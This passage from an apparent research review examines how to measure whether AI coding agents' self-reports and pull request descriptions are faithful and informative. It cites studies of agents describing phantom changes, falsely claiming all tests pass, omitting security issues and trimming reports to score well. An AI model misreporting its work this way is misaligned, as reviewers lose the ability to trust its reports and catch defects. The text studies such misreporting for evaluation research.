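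*CHI* (2026) recounts that early metrics measured overlap in wording. One of them, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that two texts share. Adding a "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but hardly changes this count.

Entailment metrics replaced the count with a classifier that estimates whether a source passage implies a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Given code that stops after three calls, a good classifier should accept "three attempts" and reject "five attempts". AlignScore (2023) was trained to do this on 4.7 million examples. Entailment scores can still match human judgement poorly. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, the best entailment score correlated at only 0.304 with human ratings of faithfulness across 51 annotated pairs. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims.

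Question-answering metrics, such as QAEval and QuestEval from 2021, compare the answers that two texts give to the same questions. To look for false statements, a model writes questions from the summary ("How many times does the client try?") and answers them from the source. A mismatch suggests an error. The same method finds omissions when the questions come from the source and the answers from the summary.

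Claim-level metrics are closest to the procedure above. FActScore (2023) splits biographies into atomic facts and checks each against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) added web searches, and MiniCheck (2024) does the checking with a small model that needs little compute.

Accuracy has improved since then, though part of the improvement comes from better test data. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 77.4% for MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims. Balanced accuracy averages a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so a checker that approves everything gets 50%. Seo and colleagues then checked the labels on 1,749 examples, many of them from the same source, and found that 6.7% were wrong and 9.1% were ambiguous. They scored checkers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of a checker's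 verdicts for a class that are right with the share of true cases in that class that it finds. After the clean-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76.0 to 86.0. MiniCheck's rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but its rank fell from second to fifth.

The data cleaning probably accounts for some of that rise. People rechecked an example only if at least one of four models had disagreed with its original label, so a wrong label that all four models agreed with would have stayed in.

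Descriptions of code changes are harder to check with simple metrics. Liu and colleagues had three small models write commit messages and hand-labelled the results. They scored each metric by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single metric they report reached 0.62, and a combination of metrics reached 0.75. BLEU, another overlap score, is listed at 0.35, but only because low overlap is the sign of a hallucination. Reversing the score gives 0.65, which is higher than 0.62, although BLEU needs a human-written message to compare with. Checkers built on language models do better. *HalluJudge* (2026), which checks code review comments at the software company Atlassian, has an F1 score of 0.85.

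### The wrong source

All these metrics treat the source as complete, which is reasonable for a news summary. Under a judging prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, a sentence is unfaithful if it "introduces information not present in the source". But new information in a self-report also fits that description, so the rule would count it as unfaithful.

In the payment report, a strict metric that checks claims against the diff counts three of the nine as supported, or 33%. If the agent deletes sentences 3 to 6, its score rises to 100%, but the reviewer loses the gateway's limit and the admission about the integration tests. The metric would also give the false sentence 5, "All unit tests pass", the same label as the honest correction "Two of the 41 unit tests fail", because the diff supports neither.

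Human annotators also can't judge some messages without checking facts about the project. Liu and colleagues gave their annotators an "Unsure" label for these cases. Depending on the model, the annotators used it for 5.6% to 16.4% of commit messages and 22.0% to 43.2% of review comments. This is better than calling the messages errors, but it leaves those that most need checking unjudged.

A reviewer can check each claim in the report against the trajectory and the environment, using the diff for claims about the code, test outputs for claims about tests, and the pages the agent opened for claims about what it read there. Somebody has to save this evidence during the run. Yang and colleagues could not restore the original environments from transcripts, and 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected remained unresolved. Xu and colleagues saved a snapshot of the workspace at each of their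 four checkpoints, so they could run hidden tests on the code as it stood when the agent reported. For work outside the laboratory, *AgentLogs* (2026) links hundreds of thousands of agent sessions on GitHub to the pull requests they produced, so researchers can compare a pull request's description with what the agent did in the session.

Checkers that work from trajectories range from poor to good. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, detected hallucinations in agent runs with 66–72% accuracy in English and 50–65% in Chinese. Yang and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on 2,356 claims from real coding sessions. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it reached a macro-F1 of 80.4%. Their checker, FaithDetector, has the same model look for particular kinds of error, such as a result credited to the wrong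 version, and reached 93.1%. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple request, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

### 23,247 pull requests

One large study of agents' descriptions does use the diff as its source, but to look for gross mismatches rather than to check single claims. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, took 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents and gave each a similarity score:

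$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t.$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, $s_f$ measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files changed, and $s_t$ measures whether the wording fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counts as high inconsistency. A complete mismatch in file types always puts the score below 0.61, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.60.

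The method could easily miss a false "All unit tests pass". It could also penalise sentence 4, which is honest, if it treats a mention of integration tests as a claim that the agent changed them.

To set the threshold and test the score, two people labelled 600 pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Of those the score flagged, 74% were misaligned, and they made up 55% of all the misaligned ones. Across the whole collection, the score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. If its error rates were the same there, the true number of misaligned pull requests would be about 550, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample.

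Yang and colleagues checked reports against the trajectory and counted any with at least one unfaithful claim, while Gong and colleagues counted descriptions that fit their diffs badly as a whole. This is why Yang and colleagues' figure, 37.24%, is far higher.

To examine what goes wrong, the annotators added 374 flagged pull requests to the 600, for a total of 974. They found 432 of these to be partially or wholly misaligned and sorted them into eight types. In 45.4% of the 432, the agent described changes it had not made, which Gong and colleagues call phantom changes. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text. The other five types make up about 14%. Since the score flagged many of these cases, the proportions of each type may differ among the mismatches it missed.

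Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with high inconsistency between description and diff, and 80.0% of the rest. A failed run could cause both an inaccurate description and a rejection, so this gap doesn't show that reviewers reject work because its description is inaccurate. For example, an agent might open a pull request, describe what it is going to do and then stop before committing any code. The description is inconsistent with the diff, but the reviewer closes the request because there is nothing to merge, and would have done so even if the description had been accurate ("I did not finish"). Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look out for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that this happens.

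The figures for single agents support the same conclusion. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 pull requests flagged for high inconsistency, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those, compared with 59.4% of Copilot's other pull requests. When Copilot is excluded, the published rates imply that projects accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest, which reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to 20. Flagged pull requests also received fewer comments and reviews on average than the rest, which fits abandoned work better than reviewers arguing over a misleading text.

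Gong and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task, the number of files and the amount of code changed, and the association remained. It did not control for whether the code worked or whether the agent finished. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause. An experiment could establish it by giving reviewers the same diff with either an accurate or an inaccurate description, chosen at random.

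The merge times also call for caution, because a few very slow merges seem to account for much of the difference. Flagged pull requests that were merged took 55.8 hours on average, against 16.0 for the others. But there were only 115 flagged pull requests in that average, and the 112 included in the breakdown by agent averaged about 34 hours.

### Is similarity to the diff a merit?

Agents' descriptions look better when compared with people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) applied three measures of alignment to samples of 647 agent-written and 571 human-written pull requests. Two of the measures use embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

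| Measure | What it compares | Agents (median) | People (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-commit similarity | The pull request's description with its commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Patch-commit similarity | The actual commit message with one that a model wrote from the diff | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Consistency score | GPT-4o's rating of the commit message against criteria for good messages | 4 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |

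Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits better than people do but summarise whole pull requests less well. The difference in PR-commit similarity is small, and that measure rewards repetition. An agent that copies its only commit message into the description gets a perfect score, whether or not the message is true.

More seriously, patch-commit similarity favors messages that restate the diff. The model that writes the comparison message is given only the diff, so its message can't contain a test result or a reason that the code doesn't show. The closer an agent's message is to this one, the less new information it can contain. "Added retries to charge()" would score well, and the sentence about the gateway's limit would score worse. The agents' 0.72 may therefore mean that they describe code more accurately than people do, or that they restate it more.

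GPT-4o also rates the agents higher, which is some evidence for accuracy. But 4 out of 10 is still a low mark, and Pham and Ghaleb warn that language models may give higher ratings to text written by language models.

A second comparison, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), directly measured how similar descriptions were to their diffs. Using CodeBERT, a model trained on code and text, it found an average similarity of 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. The study takes this as a sign that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits. However, the scores hardly vary within either group, so CodeBERT may give nearly any description of a code change a high score.

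Low similarity is still a useful warning sign because it can reveal a phantom change or a placeholder. But it can also mean that the agent wrote mostly about things outside the diff, so someone has to read the flagged descriptions. High similarity is harder to interpret without a separate measure of redundancy.

### What the agent leaves out

An agent trained on precision alone would learn to write less. If the agent deletes sentence 5 from the payment report, precision rises from 86% to 100%, although the reviewer still doesn't know that two tests failed. If it also deletes sentence 4, precision stays at 100% but coverage falls from 75% to 50%.

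Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the code for it. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error along with the true account of the other six places. A better correction keeps that account and flags the exception. They suggest testing whether a scoring method can distinguish three reports on the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one hedged too heavily.

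Omissions can matter more than false statements. In the module-shadowing study, the final report never mentioned the security issue in most of the runs where the payload executed. A checker that verifies only the claims in the report would miss these omissions.

To measure omissions, an evaluator has to start from the trajectory and list what the report should contain. Xu and colleagues do this with their questions, and their results show that counting mentions isn't enough. Two annotators examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover from reports. They estimated that 55% to 59% of the loss came from facts the agent had mentioned with too little detail, and 34% to 42% from facts it had not mentioned. In a further test on reports that had mentioned a fact with too little detail, adding another bare mention made no difference. Adding evidence from the run improved recovery by 19 percentage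 points over the bare mention, but the researchers chose that evidence with the correct answers in view, which inflates the improvement.

Reports can cover more without being longer. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full record rewrite the reports at about the same total length. Readers then answered 75% of the questions correctly, up from 67%.

Deciding which facts belong on the list is a matter of judgement. Xu and colleagues asked two models which questions mattered to a supervisor, and the models agreed on 87% of the questions that both labelled. An evaluator who uses a single model to write the list, answer the questions and grade the answers should repeat at least part of the work with another model. Xu and colleagues did this with a second set of models on the same runs and found a gap of 39.8 points between reports and the full record, close to the original 40.7.

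### Errors by the judge

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked their judge by hand and found it unreliable. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, handled the claims that simple matching rules could not classify. In a sample of 99 such claims, it marked 67% as supported by the log, while a human coder marked only 36%. The judge alone marked 37 claims as supported, and the human alone marked 7. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.185. The only conclusion they drew from the judge's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported was that the true share was probably higher.

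A judge can also be too strict. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that `npm install` had created a particular file. The file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. FaithDetector flagged the claim anyway because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards.

Judges can also have trouble applying the "uncheckable" label. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims about large databases and found that they had trouble identifying claims that there was no evidence to decide. A judge with this weakness will label sentence 6 of the payment report "supported" or "contradicted", which changes the precision without adding any new evidence.

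Human labels are also imperfect. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026), two staff members checked 507 findings that an agent had gathered about researchers' careers, each with its source. Their agreement on whether to keep a finding had a kappa of only 0.43. Yang and colleagues had one person label the claims and another verify them, and warn that these labels may share errors with the detector.

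Even a good judge becomes less reliable as false claims become rarer. Let $\pi$ be the true share of unfaithful claims, $r$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of faithful claims that it wrongly flags. The share of claims it flags is

$$q = \pi r + (1-\pi) f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

FaithDetector's results give $r = 0.87$ and $f = 0.022$. About a fifth of the claims in its test were unfaithful, so nine alarms in ten were correct. If only 1% of an agent's claims were unfaithful, the same detector would flag about 3% of all claims, and roughly seven alarms in ten would be false. An evaluator can use the second formula to correct the overall rate, but only with values of $r$ and $f$ measured on a hand-checked sample of the same kind of reports. The formula cannot identify which alarms are false, so somebody still has to check the claims that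 matter for accepting the work.

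## Separating new content from restatement

Six of the nine claims in the payment report match the trajectory, but three of those six (the added retries, the three attempts and the increasing delays) describe lines the reviewer can read in the diff. An evaluator can find such claims quickly by checking each sentence against the diff or by measuring how well a language model can predict it from the code. A slower method is to give reviewers a text written by a model that never did the work, and see whether they make worse decisions than they do with the agent's report.

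### Verifying a sentence from the diff alone

Code comments had this problem long before agent reports did. In *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments*, Louis and Barr (2018) define comment entailment. A method, which is a named block of code such as charge(), entails a comment sentence if a developer can verify the sentence from the method alone. In one of their examples, a method returns the minimum part size for uploads. The first sentence of its comment repeats the method's name. A later sentence is a warning that too low a value slows transfers, which a reader could not learn from the method.

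The entailment test only removes sentences that can't be new to a careful reader. It doesn't measure quality. A short summary of a long method is removed because the method entails it, though most readers are glad to have the summary, while a worthless comment pasted from an unrelated project is kept.

The procedure for an agent's report is the same as checking claims against the diff, but "unsupported" marks a sentence as possibly new rather than suspect. The diff entails sentences 1 and 2 of the payment report, but not sentences 3, 4 and 5.

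Sentence 6, "This makes payments more reliable", is harder to classify. The diff doesn't strictly entail it, because a retry could charge the customer twice if the gateway took the first payment but responded late. But a reviewer who sees retries will expect fewer failed payments and may find the sentence obvious, so it would be odd to call it new information.

People often disagree about such cases. Louis and Barr had five master's students with professional experience judge whether Java methods entailed the comment sentences paired with them, using 500 pairs. They dropped one student for disagreeing with the rest, but the pairwise kappas among the other four were only 0.1 to 0.29. At least three of the four agreed on 292 pairs. All four agreed on 95, and 85 of those were judged "entailed", so the students were hardly ever unanimous that a comment went beyond the code. Most of the confusion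 was between "entailed" and "partly entailed", which splitting sentences into single claims should reduce.

Whether a sentence adds anything new also depends on the baseline. Sentence 5 would add nothing, even if it were true, for a reviewer who has the repository and the time to run the unit tests.

### How much the code lowers a model's surprise

Louis and Barr built a tool called CRAIC that scores comments without asking people. It measures how easily a language model can predict each sentence in a code comment from the code. If a sentence is very easy to predict, a developer could probably have inferred it from the code.

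The score is perplexity. For a sentence of $n$ words and a method $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{pp} = P(w_1 \ldots w_n \mid M)^{-1/n}.$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words. Suppose a model gives each word of "Added retries to charge()" a probability of 1/20 without the diff in its input and 1/2 with it. Its perplexity falls from 20 to 2, a drop of 3.3 bits per word.

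Louis and Barr trained their models on 3 million pairs of methods and comment sentences from open-source Java projects. On sentences outside the training data, a model that saw only comments had a perplexity of 9.87. A model that also saw the beginning and end of each method had a perplexity of 5.31, which is about 0.9 bits less uncertainty per word. The two models differed in size and design, so the code may not account for all of the difference. A similar model had a perplexity of 58 on newspaper text, so comments are formulaic enough to be much easier to predict than news, even without the code.

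The extremes of the ranking look sensible. At the low end, "Setter method for 'name' tag attribute" scored 1.03 and "compares this uuid with the specified uuid" scored 1.56. At the high end, "Such error prevents checking out and creating new branch" scored 149.84, and a comment about stopping badly written applications from holding on to memory they no longer need scored 73.20.

The scores also follow the students' judgements, at least on the 292 pairs where most of them agreed:

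| Majority judgement | Pairs | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 237 | 2.30 |
| Partly entailed | 12 | 7.35 |
| Not entailed | 39 | 13.35 |
| Unrelated to the method | 4 | 1,206 |

The last row has only four cases, but it shows that surprise is a flawed measure of new information, because the sentences with the highest surprise had nothing to do with the code.

This follows from the arithmetic. Write $s$ for a sentence and $b$ for the baseline, here the diff. The model's total surprise at the sentence splits into two parts:

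$$-\log p(s) = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(s\mid b)}{p(s)}}_{\text{overlap with the diff}} + \underbrace{\big(-\log p(s\mid b)\big)}_{\text{what is left}}.$$

The overlap is the drop in surprise when the model is given the diff. The remainder is everything the diff doesn't help predict, such as a fact from the gateway's documentation, an invented fact, a typo, or a paragraph about something else. If the agent had falsely written that the gateway blocks a *sixth* call, that sentence would have scored about the same as the true one.

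CRAIC ranks sentences by the remainder per word and ignores the overlap, which causes the opposite error with stock phrases. "All unit tests pass" is so common that a model can predict it without seeing the code. CRAIC would probably mark it as redundant, although the diff doesn't contain the test results. The accurate statement, "Two of the 41 unit tests fail", would correctly score as more informative, but only because people write it less often. Comparing surprise with and without the diff avoids this mistake, because surprise at sentence 1 should fall steeply once the model sees the code, while surprise at sentence 5 should be low either way.

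Sentence 4 shows that surprise is only loosely related to importance. A reviewer needs "I could not run the integration tests" more than any other sentence in the report, but a model that has processed many agents' reports would assign fairly low surprise to it, because agents often lack credentials.

CRAIC also had trouble with meaning. In one comment, the programmer explained that two variables were positions in a list of results and not primary keys (identifiers of database rows). Three of the four students judged that the method didn't entail this, but CRAIC gave the comment a perplexity of only 1.12. Louis and Barr attributed the error to the model's insensitivity to the word "not". The scores also hardly separated reasons from descriptions, though reasons are what a reviewer would hope such a score could find. On comments that other researchers had sorted by purpose, sentences that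 gave a reason for the code had a median perplexity of 11.02, compared with 10.54 for sentences that summarised what the code does. The comparison is weak because only 25 sentences gave a reason.

### Later measures and stronger models

A simpler score from 2024 does without a neural network. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MESIA*, remove from a comment every word that also occurs in the method's signature (its name, parameters and return type) and add up the rarity of the rest:

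$$\mathrm{MESIA}(C) = -\frac{1}{\mathrm{len}(C)}\sum_{w \in C,\; w \notin \text{signature}} \log p(w).$$

About 20% of the comments in a popular dataset scored below 3, and nearly all of those only described what the method does. Comments that scored above 6 included every kind, and the comment-writing models of the time reproduced them badly. The score is easy to compute, but it is also easy to inflate without adding information. Changing "retries" to "reattempts" would raise it, and a string of rare words would get the highest score.

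The evidence so far suggests that a stronger model's surprise is still a poor guide to what readers find difficult or new, though that evidence concerns code rather than comments. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of code with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a far larger model than CRAIC's. On 50 Java methods, the correlation between perplexity and how badly people did on questions about the code was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. They also looked at 171 cases where developers had accepted a change meant to make code easier to understand, and the older version had the higher perplexity in only 47% of them. Spikes in perplexity came from difficult logic, but also from fixed values, punctuation and the way the model splits text into pieces. Results also varied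 between models.

Agents' reports are full of similar items, such as file names, version numbers and test counts. A report that ended with a 40-character commit identifier would score as very informative on this measure.

Eight years after CRAIC, Barr returned to the question in *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026), which models how readable people find code. Wang and Barr left out the difficulty of predicting comments because it doesn't show whether a comment helps the reader. Instead, they compared how easily a model predicts the same code with and without the preceding comment. Neither of their two measures based on this comparison was among the 11 features they selected from 228 candidates. Their target was readability, so the measures might still help detect redundancy.

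### Tests that reward restatement

Turning the measurement round changes less than it seems to. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\log\frac{p(s \mid b)}{p(s)} = \log\frac{p(s,b)}{p(s)\,p(b)} = \log\frac{p(b \mid s)}{p(b)}.$$

For an ideal model, seeing the code makes the comment easier to predict by the same number of bits as seeing the comment makes the code easier to predict. This number, the pointwise mutual information of the two texts, measures their overlap. Whether overlap is good depends on which text the reader already has. *Unsupervised Extractive Summarization using Pointwise Mutual Information* (Padmakumar and He, 2021) selects summary sentences that have high overlap with the document, so that they are relevant, and low overlap with the summary so far, so that they aren't redundant.

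Much of the research on summaries assumes the reader doesn't have the document. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021), for example, scores a summary by how much it helps a language model predict the full text. That goal makes sense for a busy newspaper reader, but less so for a code reviewer, who already has the full text open.

AfterVibe, a system from Meta, takes the same approach to code. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, had a language model read a developer's conversation with a coding assistant and the resulting diff, and write a specification. An agent that had seen neither the conversation nor the diff then tried to rebuild the change from the specification alone. They scored each rebuild out of 6:

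$$\text{score} = 3t + 2v + a,$$

where $t$ is the share of tests that the new code passes, $v$ is the share of expected behaviours it shows, and $a$ is 1 if a model judges that the change as a whole matches the developer's intent and 0 otherwise.

Across tasks from Meta's own code, AfterVibe's specifications averaged 5.06, compared with 4.23 for the descriptions developers had written for their reviewers. In one case, a developer had described a rewritten clean-up tool quite clearly, but the agent working from this description merged two kinds of failure that the original code kept separate, and scored 0.5. The agent working from AfterVibe's specification scored a full 6.

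It doesn't follow that the developers wrote worse descriptions. They were writing for people who had the code, so they had no need to spell out every rule in it, and their texts were less than a third as long. Paltenghi and Chandra make the point about the audience themselves. They also tested what happens when a specification copies more of the diff:

| Style of specification | Distinctive terms copied from the diff | Score out of 6 |
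|---|---|---|
| Short and abstract | 23.7% | 4.81 |
| Standard | 38.6% | 5.06 |
| Keeps code details | 62.6% | 5.55 |

Reports that copied more produced better rebuilds, and the largest gain was in the judge's verdict $a$, which favours a close match to the original. A report that pasted in the entire diff would presumably score near 6 but be worthless to a reviewer.

The rebuild test would therefore rank the payment report's sentences almost backwards. An agent writing the retry code needs sentences 1 and 2. Sentence 3 helps a little because it explains why the limit matters, and sentence 4 doesn't help.

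One section of AfterVibe's template suits a reviewer better. It lists "undiscoverable facts", meaning names, thresholds and constraints that an engineer could not infer from the existing code. Some of these are in the diff anyway, such as the list of return codes for the clean-up tool. Another entry records that a service has no rate limiter of its own, which is why the new code must restrict how many requests it sends at once. A reviewer could easily see the restriction in the diff without knowing the reason for it. The payment gateway's call limit belongs in the same section.

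### Replacing the report with an outside summary

None of the measures so far shows whether a sentence matters to anybody. Suppose the payment report had a seventh sentence, "I read the README first." It could be true, impossible to verify from the diff and hard to guess from the code, but it wouldn't change any reviewer's decision.

The substitution test measures whether reviewers make better decisions with the agent's self-report than with a summary that an outside model writes from the diff. The evaluator collects changes whose quality is already known, for instance from hidden tests, and has the outside model summarize each one at about the same length and in the same format as the self-report. Reviewers then get one of the two texts at random, without knowing which. If they decide as well with the outside summary, the agent's own account added nothing to their decisions, and the project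 could just as well generate its summaries from the diff. The outside model should be at least as capable as the agent, because a weaker one would make the self-report look better than it is.

A self-report can still add something new when it helps reviewers only as much as an outside summary does, because the two texts may help in different ways. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 defective changes with either text alone. The outside summary might draw their attention to odd code, while the self-report lists what the agent didn't test. If they catch 75 with both texts, the self-report did contribute something. A fair version of this check gives the comparison group two outside summaries by different models, so that both groups read the same amount.

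The outside model can recover some kinds of content more fully than others. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) describes a system for writing commit messages that takes what changed from the diff. The reason for the change cannot be fully recovered from the diff, so the system infers the most plausible intention.

An outside summary of the payment change would contain sentences 1 and 2 and very likely something like sentence 6, but it could not contain sentence 4. In place of sentence 3, the model might write that three attempts "avoid overloading the gateway". This is a good guess and reads just as well, but the next developer would not learn from it that a fourth call fails. Outside summaries also need to be checked for truth. If the baseline includes the repository and the model may run code, its summary could be more accurate than the agent's report about the unit tests, because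 the model can report the two failures that the agent denies in sentence 5.

A study of code comments suggests further controls. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took comments that strong models had written at the top of their solutions to programming problems and had weaker models continue from them. Comments from correct solutions raised the weaker models' success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the researchers had a model falsify one step in the comment without changing its length or tone. Comments written for a different problem lowered success by 20.8 points, and random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9. The weaker models were therefore using the comments' content, even when it was wrong.

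Both controls can also be used for reviews. One group of reviewers could get a report on a different change, which would show how much any text affects their reviews. Another group could get the agent's report with one fact altered, such as "a fourth call" changed to "a sixth call". If this group does as well as reviewers with the unaltered report, the original fact didn't help.

### Eighteen models explain themselves

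The substitution experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used explanations of answers rather than reports on work. Eighteen models answered questions with two possible answers and explained their choices. Most of the questions were about records from real datasets, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Five predictor models then guessed how each model would answer a similar question that differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The experiment used 7,000 of these counterfactual questions.

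If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations deliver. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20 points, or 30%. A negative gain means the explanations made prediction worse. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%, which correspond to between 3.8 and 10.8 points of accuracy.

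On their own, these gains don't show that the models know anything special about themselves, because any sensible discussion of heart disease might help a predictor. So the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another family's | Difference in points (95% interval) |
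|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

For every model family, its own explanations produced a larger gain than explanations from other families, even when those came from stronger models. But the other families' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Someone who compared only the results with and without explanations would have credited GPT-5's explanations with the whole 35.9% gain, though only about 4 points of it depended on GPT-5 writing them.

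Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which the outsiders couldn't see. The Gemma models don't reason this way and had the smallest advantage, though it was still above zero.

Some explanations misled the predictors. Across the ten models with published figures, the share of explanations that left all five predictors with the wrong answer ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%, and it was highest for the smallest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. When the men and women were exchanged, it swerved, although a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would let the car go straight again.

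Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger share of model-specific content when they used free-form answers to questions about a passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised a judge's accuracy at predicting the model's other answers by 18 to 24 points, while explanations the model wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 when the judge predicted other models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the task. In one example, the reasoning included a detail the judge had overlooked in the passage, which mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine.

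An agent's closing report is also written afterwards, so the small gain from such explanations is not encouraging, but neither experiment tested reports of actions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the explanations concerned how a model would classify similar cases. An outsider can often guess that from general knowledge, since most models will treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease. But an outsider could not guess from general knowledge that the credentials were missing on a particular afternoon, so the author's advantage could well be larger for reports on work. It could also be smaller in practice if agents leave such facts out, as the coding agents in Xu and colleagues' study often did.

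### Two sentences out of six

The table applies all three tests and the earlier check for truth to the payment report. The entries for surprise and for the outside summary are estimates, because nobody has run a model on this invented case.

| Sentence | Verifiable from the diff? | Surprise without the diff, then with it | In an outside summary? | True? | New and true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
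| 1. Added retries | Yes | High, then low | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Three attempts, increasing delays | Yes | High, then low | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. The gateway blocks a fourth call | No | High, then fairly high | No | Yes, apart from the agent's motive | **Yes** |
| 4. Integration tests not run, no credentials | No | Medium, then medium | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| 5. All unit tests pass | No | Low, then low | No | No | No |
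| 6. Payments are more reliable | No | Low, then low | Probably | Uncheckable | No |

The tests give conflicting results for sentences 5 and 6. Both pass the entailment test, since the diff establishes neither. Both score low on surprise, but only because their wording is so common. The substitution test separates them, because an outsider would probably write sentence 6 but would have no grounds for sentence 5. The test output then shows that sentence 5 is false, which leaves sentences 3 and 4. Sentence 3 should stop a reviewer from asking for a fourth attempt, and sentence 4 gives the reviewer a reason to find credentials and run the integration tests before merging.

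## Comparing AI reviewers with and without the agent's account

Sentences 3 and 4 of the payment report are true and new, but a reviewer might have made the same decision without them. A with-and-without test measures this directly by having a reviewer judge the same set of changes with and without the agent's report. The evaluator then compares both sets of decisions with outcomes known from hidden tests. This is awkward with human reviewers because they remember changes they have already reviewed, but an AI model can start each review afresh and judge the same change under every condition, as often as the budget allows.

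### Keeping everything else the same

The set needs acceptable changes as well as defective ones, because a reviewer that rejects everything catches every defective change. The catch rate is the share of defective changes the reviewer rejects, and over-rejection is the share of acceptable changes it rejects. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o came fairly close to rejecting everything. When asked to judge short programs and explain its verdicts, it accepted none of the buggy programs on two benchmarks, but it rejected 58.5% and 74.1% of the correct ones.

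The good and defective changes should also be alike in other respects. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handles every case correctly, then inserted one fault at a time, so that almost every faulty run could be compared with a clean twin. Some faults, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, leave the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged their clean twins just as often, because the text it read was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference:

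$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean twins flagged}.$$

$\Delta$ was zero for this judge. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

A twin of the payment change would be a version that passes all 41 unit tests. Both reports would include the sentence "All unit tests pass", which would be true only of the twin, so the sentence couldn't help a reviewer tell the two versions apart.

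The reviewer's instructions have to stay fixed too. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked it only about the reply, $\Delta$ on the same faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A study that gives the reviewer the agent's report and also tells it to check the report's claims can't separate the effect of the report from the effect of the instruction. All conditions should also run in the same period on the same software, because the software that runs the model can affect the results. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version two months after the first runs, the rate at which the judge flagged the same faults fell from 34%–76% to 20%–26%.

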